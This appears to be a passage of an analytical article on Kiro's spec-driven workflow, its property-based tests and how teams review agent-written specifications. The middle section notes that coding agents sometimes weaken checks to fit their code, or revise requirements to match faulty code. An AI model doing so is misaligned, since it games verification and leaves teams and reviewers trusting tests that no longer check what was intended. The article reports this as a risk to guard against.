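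The solver also checks for situations that the rules leave open. For example, when nobody is submitting or cancelling an order, and the order is not already cancelled and refunded, only the general ban on backorders applies. This gap may be harmless, since nothing has happened that needs a response, so Kiro prompts the user to say whether it is intentional.

Finally, Kiro generates concrete behaviours that the requirements allow or forbid. There can be too many to show, so a model selects those that seem surprising given the user's request. For example, a specification might allow a program to use stored data when fresh data is available. Showing such a behaviour to the user can reveal a bad rule even if every translation agreed, but only if the model selects it.

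The solver reasons exactly, but about the translation rather than the user's intent. Miller (2026), of Amazon Web Services (AWS), writes in *How Neurosymbolic AI Keeps AI Coding Agents Honest* that such systems deliver "provably correct" results. In his example, a solver proves that notifying users of all account changes contradicts letting them opt out of notifications. The two rules do conflict if the opt-out covers account changes, but both can hold if it covers only marketing messages. A model has to decide which meaning is intended before the solver can prove anything.

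Kiro's own account is more cautious. It identifies the main weakness as unwritten background knowledge, for example that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. Without that knowledge, the solver reports conflicts in situations that can never occur. To supply it, Kiro asks a model for background facts several times and keeps those that recur often enough. This should reduce false alarms, but it also builds the model's habitual assumptions into the standard.

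### Where the circle can close again

Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* describes a traffic light simulator with the requirement that no two directions be green at the same time. Kiro turned this requirement into the property that at most one direction is green after any sequence of operations, and then into a Hypothesis test. At many real crossings, opposite directions are green together. If a user wanted this and did not notice that the requirement forbade it, the code, the property and the test would be consistent with one another but wrong. The property is also weak, since a simulator whose lights never turned green would satisfy it.

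A user who reads the requirements can catch the mistake. In Kiro's standard workflow, the user approves the requirements, the design and the task list in turn. But Sharma's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)* describes a faster mode in which Kiro asks two to four questions and then writes all three documents without stopping for approval. The user can still review them afterwards.

Amazon recommends Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* step especially for requirements that nobody has reviewed. This is sensible advice, but the step is optional and takes minutes, and users can dismiss its questions or let a model answer them. The model may choose a reasonable option, but it has no access to the user's unstated preferences, which the questions are meant to uncover.

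Property-based tests are also optional by default in Kiro, so that users can concentrate on the core implementation first, according to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*. The feature is available only in the desktop editor, not in the command-line, web or mobile versions. A project can therefore have a full written specification without any property-based tests that check it.

A test can lose its independence from the code even after it has found a fault. Agents sometimes weaken checks to fit the code, and Kiro's workflow offers the option of changing the requirement too. Kiro links each property to its requirement, which helps a reviewer see where a test came from. But if an agent revises both the property and the requirement to match faulty code, they will contain the same error despite the link. A person has to approve such a change for the requirement to remain independent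 of the code.

The way people use these tools discourages that kind of attention, because every question about intent interrupts an agent's work. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, said in *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) that one engineer on the team may have as many as 50 agents running. Kam described the engineer's job as arranging the work so that each agent can run "with as little interruption as possible".

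### What teams do with their specifications

The best outside evidence on such workflows comes from Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built specification tools, and analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public repositories.

Agents drafted most of the specifications. Most participants who used the tools but had not built one read the specifications only in part or left the review to other agents. Nearly all participants then checked the code with agent-written tests. In the repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on them. These figures do not show how many people read a file without commenting.

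Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can spread to all three. They did not measure how often this happens. Most participants who set or checked the acceptance criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. Their software may have had fewer faults, or they may only have felt more confident in it.

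Specifications also go out of date. Suppose a team requires login sessions to expire after 30 minutes, then changes the code to 60 minutes without updating the requirement. A test derived from the requirement would now fail even though the code is correct. If the team still wanted 30 minutes and an agent had written 60 by mistake, the same failure would reveal a real bug. The test result is identical in both cases, so someone has to remember or find out what the team decided.

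The study has little data on Kiro in particular. Only one interviewee was using it, and only 13 of the 266 repositories contained its files.

### Two other approaches

*PDD Kit* (2026) describes a prototype that requires human approval. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, developed it with Microsoft Research after finding that agents' tests tend to pass for the code the agent wrote rather than the code the team intended. The developers also warn about "vibe verification", in which a model writes its own formal specification and proves a statement that rules out almost nothing.

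PDD Kit uses a model to generate questions about a planned feature and record the team's answers in a document that two reviewers must approve. The tool turns as much of the document as it can into a formal specification for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and checks the rest with tests. If the proof stage exposes a contradiction in the specification, the team decides how to resolve it.

Two approvals are a stronger safeguard than an optional question, but programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment noticed only about half of the incorrect assertions. If two such reviewers made unrelated mistakes, both would miss about a quarter of the incorrect assertions, and more if the same errors fooled both. GitHub Next's reviewers read statements of intent rather than assertions, so their rate may differ. A diagram on the project's page shows people spending more time on plans and less on code,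 but GitHub Next labels the proportions as illustrative.

Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, focuses on the tests themselves. In slides on its experiments with property-based tests for model-written code, Antithesis (2026) says libraries like Hypothesis are very good at generating adversarial data. Their techniques include producing duplicate values, searching a program's source for literal values to try, and using special generators for awkward data types. A duplicate value would expose the faulty quicksort, and the list that contained `__proto__` works similarly. None of these techniques supplies the property to test. The company's podcast episode *Hypothesis vs. hallucinations* covers how hard it is to get developers to think in invariants, a difficulty the engineers at Jane Street also reported.

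Antithesis has a commercial interest in the method. It employs MacIver and Liam DeVoe, another of Hypothesis's main developers, and has released Hegel, a family of property-based testing libraries that it designed to work with its paid product. The first Hegel library is for Rust.

### Claims and measurements

Amazon supports its main claims about Kiro with very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
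|---|---|
| Property-based tests find bugs more effectively than example-based tests | A stated belief, with worked examples |
| Models are "quite good" at refining and translating individual criteria | An internal evaluation, described without figures |
| Running tasks in parallel cuts the time for large specifications to about a quarter | Anecdotes |
| Vague requirements lead to wrong code | Other researchers' measurements of language models, not of Kiro |

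Kiro's account also cites a 2024 study from MIT and Airbus, which found strong results when language models classified requirements but only weak evidence that they could formalise them. The models have improved since then, so the result may be out of date. The `__proto__` case shows that Kiro's tests can find a real bug, but it is a single success that the vendor chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often they do.

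No independent study seems to have measured how many faults Kiro's property-based tests detect, or how many misunderstandings its requirements analysis prevents. Böckeler (2025) independently examined Kiro and two similar tools in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, but seven months before Amazon released the requirements analysis.

Evidence on the wider practice is also thin. One team in the Reddit discussions found that specification-driven work used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. The team reported, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Agarwal and colleagues also point to a study of 88,052 pull requests, but that study identified specification-driven work by signs such as linked issues, not by the files these tools produce.

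They propose a more direct experiment comparing acceptance criteria written by people, written by agents and reviewed by people, and written by agents without review. It would measure how many defects the resulting tests miss.
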